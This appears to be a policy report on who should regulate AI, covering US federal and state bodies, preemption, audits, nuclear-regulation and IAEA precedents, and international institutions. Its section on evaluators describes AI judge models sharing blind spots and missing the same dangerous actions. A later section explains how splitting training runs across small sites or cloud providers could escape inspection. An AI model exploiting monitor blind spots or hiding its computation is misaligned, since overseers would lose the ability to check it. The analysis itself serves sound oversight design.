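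By contrast, the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois are binding. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans. Incident reports there go to the state's emergency services office. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government, however, has far more of the relevant experts and nearly all the secret information.

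The European Union's AI Act assigns AI models and their uses to different regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model and fine the developer. National authorities supervise most AI products for particular uses, such as hiring. If a national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model inside a product, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

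Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them. Existing regulators, including those for finance, communications and data protection, apply their own laws to AI. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. With a single regulator, people harmed by an AI system would know where to complain, but the regulator would have to learn about policing, welfare and hiring from officials who already supervise those areas.

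| Body | Main work on AI | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy; is building a reporting system | Relies on existing law |
| CAISI | Tests models | None; developers agree to tests |
| California, New York and Illinois | Require incident reports, among other duties | State law |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Can demand information, order changes and impose fines |
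| EU national authorities | Supervise most AI products for particular uses | Can investigate, impose fines and withdraw a product |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | None; developers agree to tests |
| UK regulators | Supervise AI in their own fields | Existing law in each field |

### The fight over preemption

AI companies have long wanted a federal law that overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

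Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting laws such as Colorado's, and EPIC said the FTC had no such authority either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both disputes. The argument that only Congress or a court can displace a state law seems sound, but the administration has influenced states without either. Colorado replaced its AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements.

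Similarly, in Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote.

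In Congress, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, worked on a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge state measures in court.

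On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The largest developers would have the heaviest duties, including independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children, and their rules for people and companies that use AI.

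Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of work in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

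### One rulebook or fifty

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that a company operating nationwide needs one consistent standard. At a debate with Fiefia and Butler on 1 December, he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He also said that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports the exchange.

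The example is persuasive because a company cannot obey two contradictory rules, however careful it is. But if two states' rules differ only in strictness, the company can follow the stricter one everywhere. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer who always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. A bill limited to developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations would also do little for most small businesses, which train nothing close to that size.

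CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his assumption that state laws slow adoption, and it leaves out any harm that those laws prevent. He counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

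Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can copy. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the division in the original FRONTIER Act, although his own Utah bill regulated developers directly. He also objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law, though this would not settle a conflict between two states.

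A federal floor, which lets states add stricter rules, makes the country's rules depend on its most cautious state, much as any one of several watchers can raise an alarm. Suppose Congress overlooks a danger, and each of 50 states has an independent 2 per cent chance of dealing with it in a given year. The chance that at least one state does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. But if each state also has a 2 per cent chance of passing a harmful rule, companies face the same 64 per cent chance of having to obey one. A floor therefore makes most sense for duties that do little harm when they are mistaken, such as reporting an incident, and less sense for a power to stop a model's release.

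A floor could also lead to lawsuits about which law is stricter. One law might require a brief notice within a day and another a full investigation within a month. Congress could avoid some of these lawsuits by requiring that each duty be compared separately, so that a developer follows the shorter deadline for notices and the fuller requirement for investigations.

None of the three debaters expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If they all support a bill, they need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which means 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. He sees signs that such majorities may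 exist for narrower measures, including incident reporting and "kill switches" for dangerous models.

### Who should oversee AI in Congress

Congress is also debating whether to centralise its own work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee to bring the discussion into one place. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was then challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats, preferred a joint committee of both houses. He promised that it would complement existing committees without taking over their legislative work, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. His wider plan also included compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

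Committee leaders were cautious or hostile. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, who is due to lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and that Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select committee to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Schumer defeated Van Hollen on 1 December and has not said whether he wants a new committee.

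The opponents may be right even if they are acting out of self-interest. AI affects banking, defence, medicine and employment, and the committees for those subjects already have staff who understand them. But each committee may assume that another is overseeing AI as a whole, as with the committees that oversee the Department of Homeland Security. A joint committee without control of legislation could hold common hearings and gather evidence for the others, but members would have less reason to join it.

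Fewer committees would also make each chair's views more important. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, reports that more than 50 advocacy groups have asked party leaders to keep allies of large technology companies from leading the relevant committees and to reject preemption that would erase stronger state rules. The groups also want chairs to refuse money from the industry's political action committees. These groups would have more reason to worry about one powerful AI committee than about several, because a single chair sympathetic to the industry could block legislation.

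### The right number for each function

Regulating AI involves several separate jobs, and the choice between one regulator and several may differ for each. The model of local knowledge and joint action suggests that the choice depends on how much regulators gain by acting together and how much only people close to the work can know. Decisions about risk also depend on whether missing a danger or raising a false alarm does more harm.

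| Function | Value of joint action | Where the knowledge is | Costlier error | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling incidents | High | With developers and victims, but easy to report | Miss | One shared system with several readers |
| Testing for weapons-related abilities | High | With a few experts, some of it secret | Miss | One lead body and a separate check |
| Audits | Moderate | Inside each company | Either | One standard, several auditors |
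| Emergency orders | Very high | Mostly with the developer | Either, and both can be severe | One decision-maker with narrow, temporary powers |
| Rules for particular uses | Usually low | With regulators and people in each field | Depends on the use | Many regulators |

The case for a common system is strongest for pooling incident reports, though this task gives the least reason to create a powerful regulator. Suppose a report costs $500 to read and has a 2 per cent chance of revealing a real danger. Reading it is worthwhile if catching that danger would prevent more than $25,000 of harm, so officials can accept many reports that come to nothing. Deciding who should run the system is harder. Michael has the technical authority of the Pentagon behind him, but the Pentagon also buys AI from several of the companies that would report incidents to it. Developers may be less frank with a customer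 than with a body that awards no contracts.

One federal body should lead tests of weapons-related abilities, because the results do not vary by place. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in Ohio can also do so in California. Few people have the expertise to run these tests, and some tests require weapons secrets that a government cannot safely give to 50 state offices. There is good reason for one alarm to trigger more testing. A false alarm may delay a useful model, but a second test can correct the error, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights. A second team, perhaps in another country's institute, could check a sample of the results.

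Audits need a common standard but several auditors to apply it. Schruers says lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Without a common standard, a developer could choose the auditor with the easiest test. The accord's year-end deadline for hiring auditors is risky because companies may hire them before anyone has agreed what the audits should cover. But an auditor needs detailed knowledge of how one company stores its models, supervises its agents and responds to warnings. That knowledge takes time to acquire, so a single national team might review each company too briefly.

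Emergency orders are different because a partial response may achieve little. If one state orders a developer to stop running a dangerous model and the developer moves the work elsewhere, the danger remains. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a government power to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. Mistakes cost much more here than in reading reports. Suppose a halt costs users and the developer $500 million and the danger again has a 2 per cent chance of being real. The order is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than $25 billion of harm when the danger is real. One official should be able to order a halt quickly, but only on specified evidence and for a few days. A court or a commission would have to approve any extension.

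Rules for particular uses mostly belong with separate regulators. A medical regulator knows how doctors use a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator knows how a bank decides on loans. They can also make different choices about acceptable error, since missing a tumour and wrongly refusing a loan do different kinds of harm. Regulators have more reason to act together when the diagnostic tool and the loan system use the same underlying model. If the medical regulator finds that an update makes the model invent facts, the financial regulator should hear about it. The European arrangement allows for this better than a strict separation would, because national authorities can ask the AI Office for help with the model itself.

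### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

AI evaluators, like other watchers, may all miss the same threats. They increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers or search records of those models' behaviour, and the models they use may share blind spots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Models with the same developer or design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. An evaluator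 therefore gains less than it might expect by buying its second model from another company.

A comparison like this has to allow for accuracy, because two good models will agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that does so. In simplified form, it is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

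Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent and they chose among the wrong answers at random, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer about 0.3 per cent of the time, so they would be expected to agree about 81.3 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 88 per cent of the time, the measure is (0.88 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A value of zero would mean that they agree no more often than expected from their accuracy.

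Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This bias is worse than random error because the judge may be most generous to a model whose faults it shares. Both studies relied largely on questions with known answers, so they do not show how often judges overlook dangerous behaviour.

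If two judges each miss a share p of dangerous actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When each misses 20 per cent, both miss 4 per cent if their errors are independent, but 12 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. Even with this moderate correlation, the second judge still helps, but much less than a regulator would expect from the judges' separate records. Human reviewers could roughly estimate what both judges miss by checking a random sample of the actions that both passed.

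Human evaluators can also make the same mistakes. They may use the same public tests, which developers can train their models to pass, or the same contractor, as four developers did in 2026. A regulator could require at least one team to design its own tests in secret and run them on its own machines. This costs more than running a common test twice, but the second run would mostly miss the same problems as the first.

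An evaluator who sees a danger clearly can still misreport it if the company being evaluated pays them. Fiefia says Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when AI companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests this concern is justified. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit,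 and the factories reduced their pollution.

An AI model's abilities are harder to measure than factory smoke, so repeating some of an AI auditor's work may expose less. But assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would be easy to copy. Developers could still pay for the audits through a levy. After Enron, Congress chose a milder remedy. It let companies keep paying their auditors but created a public board to inspect the auditors' work.

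### The precedent of the Atomic Energy Commission

An agency may also have a conflict of interest if Congress asks it both to promote a technology and to make it safe. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme. In 1954 it made the AEC responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and regulating them.

The conflict affected what the AEC told the public. In 1965 its experts updated an older estimate of the worst possible reactor accident and found that the consequences could be more severe, mainly because reactors had become larger. The AEC did not publish the work until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, specialists from the government's own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems that the AEC had been defending. By 1974 critics had damaged the AEC's reputation so badly that Congress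 abolished the agency. Congress gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to a separate agency.

Congress also concentrated its own oversight. From 1946 a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, controlled most nuclear legislation. Its members developed expertise and could see the AEC's secrets, and supporters of a joint AI committee might hope for the same. But the committee was also one of nuclear power's strongest advocates, so the AEC's main overseer shared the agency's outlook. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

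The new regulator still performed poorly after safety was separated from promotion. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer knew about this, but nobody gave other operators an effective warning. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of a reactor core melted. A presidential commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five but put the chairman in charge during emergencies, which is close to the division suggested above between ordinary rules and emergency orders.

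American AI policy still mixes promotion with safety. Trump says the Super Intelligence Force will keep the country in the lead in AI and protect Americans' interests. The Justice Department's task force is to pursue unlawful uses of AI and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, a department that exists largely to help American business. The board might be independent if it had its own budget and its members had fixed terms, but the AEC's history is a reason to put it elsewhere.

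Supporters of a mixed role can reply that an agency responsible only for safety will care too little about the benefits it delays. The public may blame it for an accident but will seldom notice a medicine that AI would have discovered under a less cautious rule. Critics have made a similar complaint about the NRC, and in 2024 Congress told it to ensure that its licensing does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. But a safety agency can weigh these benefits in its decisions without also having to promote the industry.

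### One strong regulator

The best argument for a single regulator is that few people can do the work. Suppose there are 40 specialists who can test models for biological dangers, and a proper test needs a team of ten. A single agency could run four teams, but five agencies with eight specialists each could not run any unless they shared staff. Butler, who opposes giving up state protections, also doubts that existing federal agencies have the necessary expertise and coordination. He thinks a more unified federal structure could help with risks to computer security and critical infrastructure.

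One regulator could also hold the necessary secrets more safely and respond faster. If four agencies must approve an urgent order, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of replying within a day, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent. With one regulator, developers would know whom to call, and an official who received an alarming report could not dismiss it as another agency's responsibility.

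Having several regulators can also weaken oversight if companies can choose among them. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risks, but the American system of several bank regulators has not always worked well. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers should not be able to escape a strict evaluator by moving to a lenient one.

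But one regulator would also be easier to capture, meaning it might come to serve the companies it supervises. It would depend on a handful of developers for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Persuading one agency takes less effort than persuading the FTC, several federal departments and the states. A small state office may be easier to influence than a well-funded national agency, however, so the number of regulators matters less than whether a captured one can stop the others from acting. A captured federal regulator would have that power under ceiling preemption but not under floor preemption.

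Even an honest regulator could choose the wrong test. If every developer had to pass that test and no state could require another, the whole industry would have the same blind spot. The regulator could reduce this risk by paying outside teams to look for faults in its methods and by publishing any findings that don't need to stay secret. Its leaders might still ignore unwelcome results, so at least one outside team should be able to report directly to Congress.

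Concentrating power in one regulator is also dangerous because even a competent one could misuse it. An official who can halt any model could punish a company that had criticised the president, or spare one that had supported him. Fixed terms may offer limited protection, given how easily Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2025. Emergency orders that expire soon and are quickly reviewed by a court would offer more protection.

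Clayton's position also raises a concern about secrecy. Congress kept the CIA out of internal security work in 1947, but the DNI now leads a task force whose reporting system may collect information about American companies, their employees and the people who use their models. A report of a hacked AI agent, for example, could include private messages or medical records that the agent had read. Congress could require developers to remove such material unless it is needed to understand the incident, and forbid intelligence agencies from searching the reports for unrelated information about Americans.

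## One international AI authority or several

A US order to halt a dangerous model would not bind a developer in China or anyone abroad who had already copied the model. Some governments therefore want an international body, and they usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example. Since 1957 the agency has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries do not turn it into weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors did their assigned work in Iraq but missed a secret weapons programme.

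### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has, and IAEA inspectors compare the declaration with their own counts and measurements. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

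IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information about it. National governments held the little additional information that existed.

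Checking the declared buildings more carefully would hardly have helped. Suppose that nine out of ten countries that cheat do so at undeclared sites. Inspectors who catch 90 per cent of cheating at declared sites will find only 9 per cent of all cheats, and perfect inspectors would find only 10 per cent. If the inspectors with the 90 per cent detection rate also had a source that revealed three in ten of the hidden sites, they would find 36 per cent of all cheats.

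The IAEA's agreements already allowed special inspections at undeclared places, and the countries that drafted the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material that a country reported. But in practice, the agency examined declared facilities one at a time and did not assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Its head of safeguards, Pierre Goldschmidt, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that the old system had "tacitly assumed" that declarations were complete.

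Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to reveal its nuclear sites. The first team found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. But its members noticed that Tarmiya, where Iraq said it had made transformers, had needed a huge supply of electricity. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium.

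Iraqi officials kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. The inspectors then arrived at another camp without notice. While guards argued with them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. In July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

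The photographs showed inspectors where to look, but people on the ground had to confirm what the objects were. Thorne also warns against dismissing calutrons as obsolete just because the United States had abandoned them. Calutrons were Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, and an analyst who looked only for modern methods would have missed them.

### Wider sources and a little more authority

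Hans Blix, the IAEA's director, told its board in 1991 that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly. He said they had to use outside information, including intelligence from member states, but remember that a government might have its own motives for supplying it. In 1993 the agency used satellite pictures from a member state to identify two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused access to them, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council.

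The board also confirmed that inspectors had to verify that declarations were complete as well as accurate. Inspectors began to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work, and made more use of public information and unannounced visits. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for agreements that give inspectors more access. Countries that accept it must report on their nuclear activities from uranium mines to waste, including research and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice.

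KAS, a German political foundation, points out that the protocol is voluntary. By December 1999 the board had approved 46 of these protocols, but only eight were in force. By the end of 2020 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Iran began applying the protocol in 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

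These reforms widened the IAEA's sources of information much more than they centralised authority. The agency gained rights of access, but only in countries that granted them. It still cannot punish a country, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty. Governments also kept their own intelligence agencies and decided what to share with it.

Inspection is much easier when a country cooperates. South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991, admitted in 1993 that it had built them, and invited the IAEA to every site involved, according to a participant's account for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2023). Even when a country resists, an international inspector can correct national agencies. In early 2003 the IAEA correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, after an American estimate of October 2002 had wrongly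 concluded that it had.

### Lessons from trade and climate

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of other international bodies to compare one AI institution with several. They count a body that only coordinates others as partly central, so some of the advantages they find do not require a body that can give orders. They consider six criteria:

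| Criterion | Which side it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements make it costly for poorer countries to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
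| Breadth against depth | Several | The Paris climate agreement has few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping (choosing the body most likely to help you) | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO, while campaigners moved talks on landmines out of a stalled forum |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements gradually grew into the WTO, but this took decades |

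Separate bodies can work against each other without meaning to. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. Similarly, one AI body might encourage developers to publish models so that poor countries can use them, while another tries to keep dangerous models from spreading.

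Negotiations in a large central body can be very slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a cut of 38 per cent, though they also covered harder subjects such as services. If an AI treaty took as long as the Kyoto Protocol, it would enter into force in 2037. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be particularly difficult because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments.

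Countries must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. If a strict treaty cuts the danger from its members' AI by 80 per cent, but those members account for only a fifth of the total danger, the total falls by 16 per cent. A weak treaty that cuts the danger from every country's AI by 20 per cent does slightly better. This trade-off may be less severe for frontier AI than for climate change, since an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. But neither country has to join, and without them even a treaty with a hundred members could leave out the countries that account for most of the danger.

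A weak central body may also be hard to replace, because its existence can discourage governments from creating a better one. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest regular renegotiation or expiry dates, and recommend watching whether existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps before centralising further. They also note that a group of separate bodies fails completely only if every member fails at once. This is reassuring only if the members do not depend on the same tests or information.

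### Who favours what in 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed that UN members work towards an international AI institution. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the institution could set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. The two leaders also want compulsory tests before release, independent audits and joint reporting of serious incidents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA and said that warnings from AI companies had prompted the proposal.

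More than 20 other countries support it, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. But when the Security Council discussed AI that month, many members said its work should not intrude on other UN agencies. The article, whose author worked at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues in response that governments can create bodies quickly when they want to. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering.

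The task force is a useful example because it has a narrow job. It cannot order a country to change its laws, but it lists countries with weak controls, which banks then treat with caution. An AI body could list countries that refuse inspections, and chip-making countries could restrict sales to them. Such efforts are fragile, though. The same article describes how a 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States.

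Trump is the main obstacle to a global AI regulator. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He fears regulation would hold the United States back in its race with China. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". China's president, Xi Jinping, has called for shared rules and technical standards. He may sincerely worry about safety, but China could also gain from rules that slow the United States.

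Outside government, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that countries have governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without waiting for another warning. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, welcomes the leaders' calls for cooperation but says the urgency requires practical solutions.

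The United States prefers to deal with China directly. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

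The results so far are modest. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the leaders expect to meet again in mid-December. Bessent did not say how either country would check that the other kept its promise.

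The warning channel is still worth having because it costs little and connects the two countries with the most to tell each other. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and in the Medicare case even OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion.

A third approach leaves testing with national bodies. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI institutes, which compare methods and run joint tests. Its founders included the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. The network has no authority over developers. It lets countries learn from one another while keeping several evaluators. Having several would be much less useful if they all adopted the same tests.

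### Training that an inspector cannot see

Someone would have to check compliance with an international limit on training powerful models. One approach is to inspect large data centres, somewhat as nuclear plants are inspected. In 2025 the largest training runs needed more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, so an inspector could find such sites and ask what they were computing. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* why this approach may become less reliable.

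Developers can train copies of a model at several sites, each on different data, and regularly combine the results. This used to require extremely fast connections, but newer methods cut the communication needed, often by as much as a factor of 500. When contributors trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet, their computers combined results only once every 38 minutes.

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. An inspector can still question that organisation. In "decentralised" training, many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge, so a regulator may have no one it can order to stop the training. No project had become fully decentralised by 2025, but some start-ups were aiming for it.

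An inspector who visits every site above 50 megawatts will find a 100-megawatt training run at a single site, but will miss it entirely if the developer spreads it over 20 five-megawatt sites. If she also visits a random tenth of small sites, she has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one part of the run. But that part may look like an ordinary small job, and her chance of seeing half the run or more is less than one in 100,000.

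A developer could also divide the work among cloud companies so that no company's share reaches a legal threshold. Each company's records might look innocent on their own, like the separate leads in FBI and CIA files before September 2001. If the companies pooled their records, they might notice the pattern of communication between the parts, though the developer could vary the timing to disguise it.

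Kryś and colleagues still see some value in counting computers. As of 2025, models trained across the internet performed worse than others of similar size. The new methods reduce communication but not the total amount of computing, so a developer still needs a great many chips. An inspector could therefore combine data on chip sales and electricity use with cloud records and tips from employees, much as the IAEA added new sources of information after Iraq.

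Even so, the nuclear comparison has limits, because enriching uranium can leave physical traces in the environment, whereas copying a trained model to another computer need not. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). His objection is stronger against an agency that tries to track every copy of every model than against one that monitors the few largest training runs.

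### One overseer or one developer

Countries could also centralise AI development by replacing competing companies with a single project under one government or a group of allies. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Others have proposed an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

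Development and oversight can be centralised separately. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear reactors but does not run them. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have created an international authority to both control and inspect all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first, and the talks failed. A country that leads in AI may be equally reluctant to give up its advantage before it trusts the inspectors.

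Supporters of a single project expect it to be more secure than several. Suppose four developers have similar models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its model to a spy in a given year. The chance that at least one loses its model is 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single project with the same protection. But spies would concentrate on a single project, and one theft could reveal everything its members knew. The Manhattan Project had strict compartmentation, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. An allied project would also have to rely on several governments to vet its staff.

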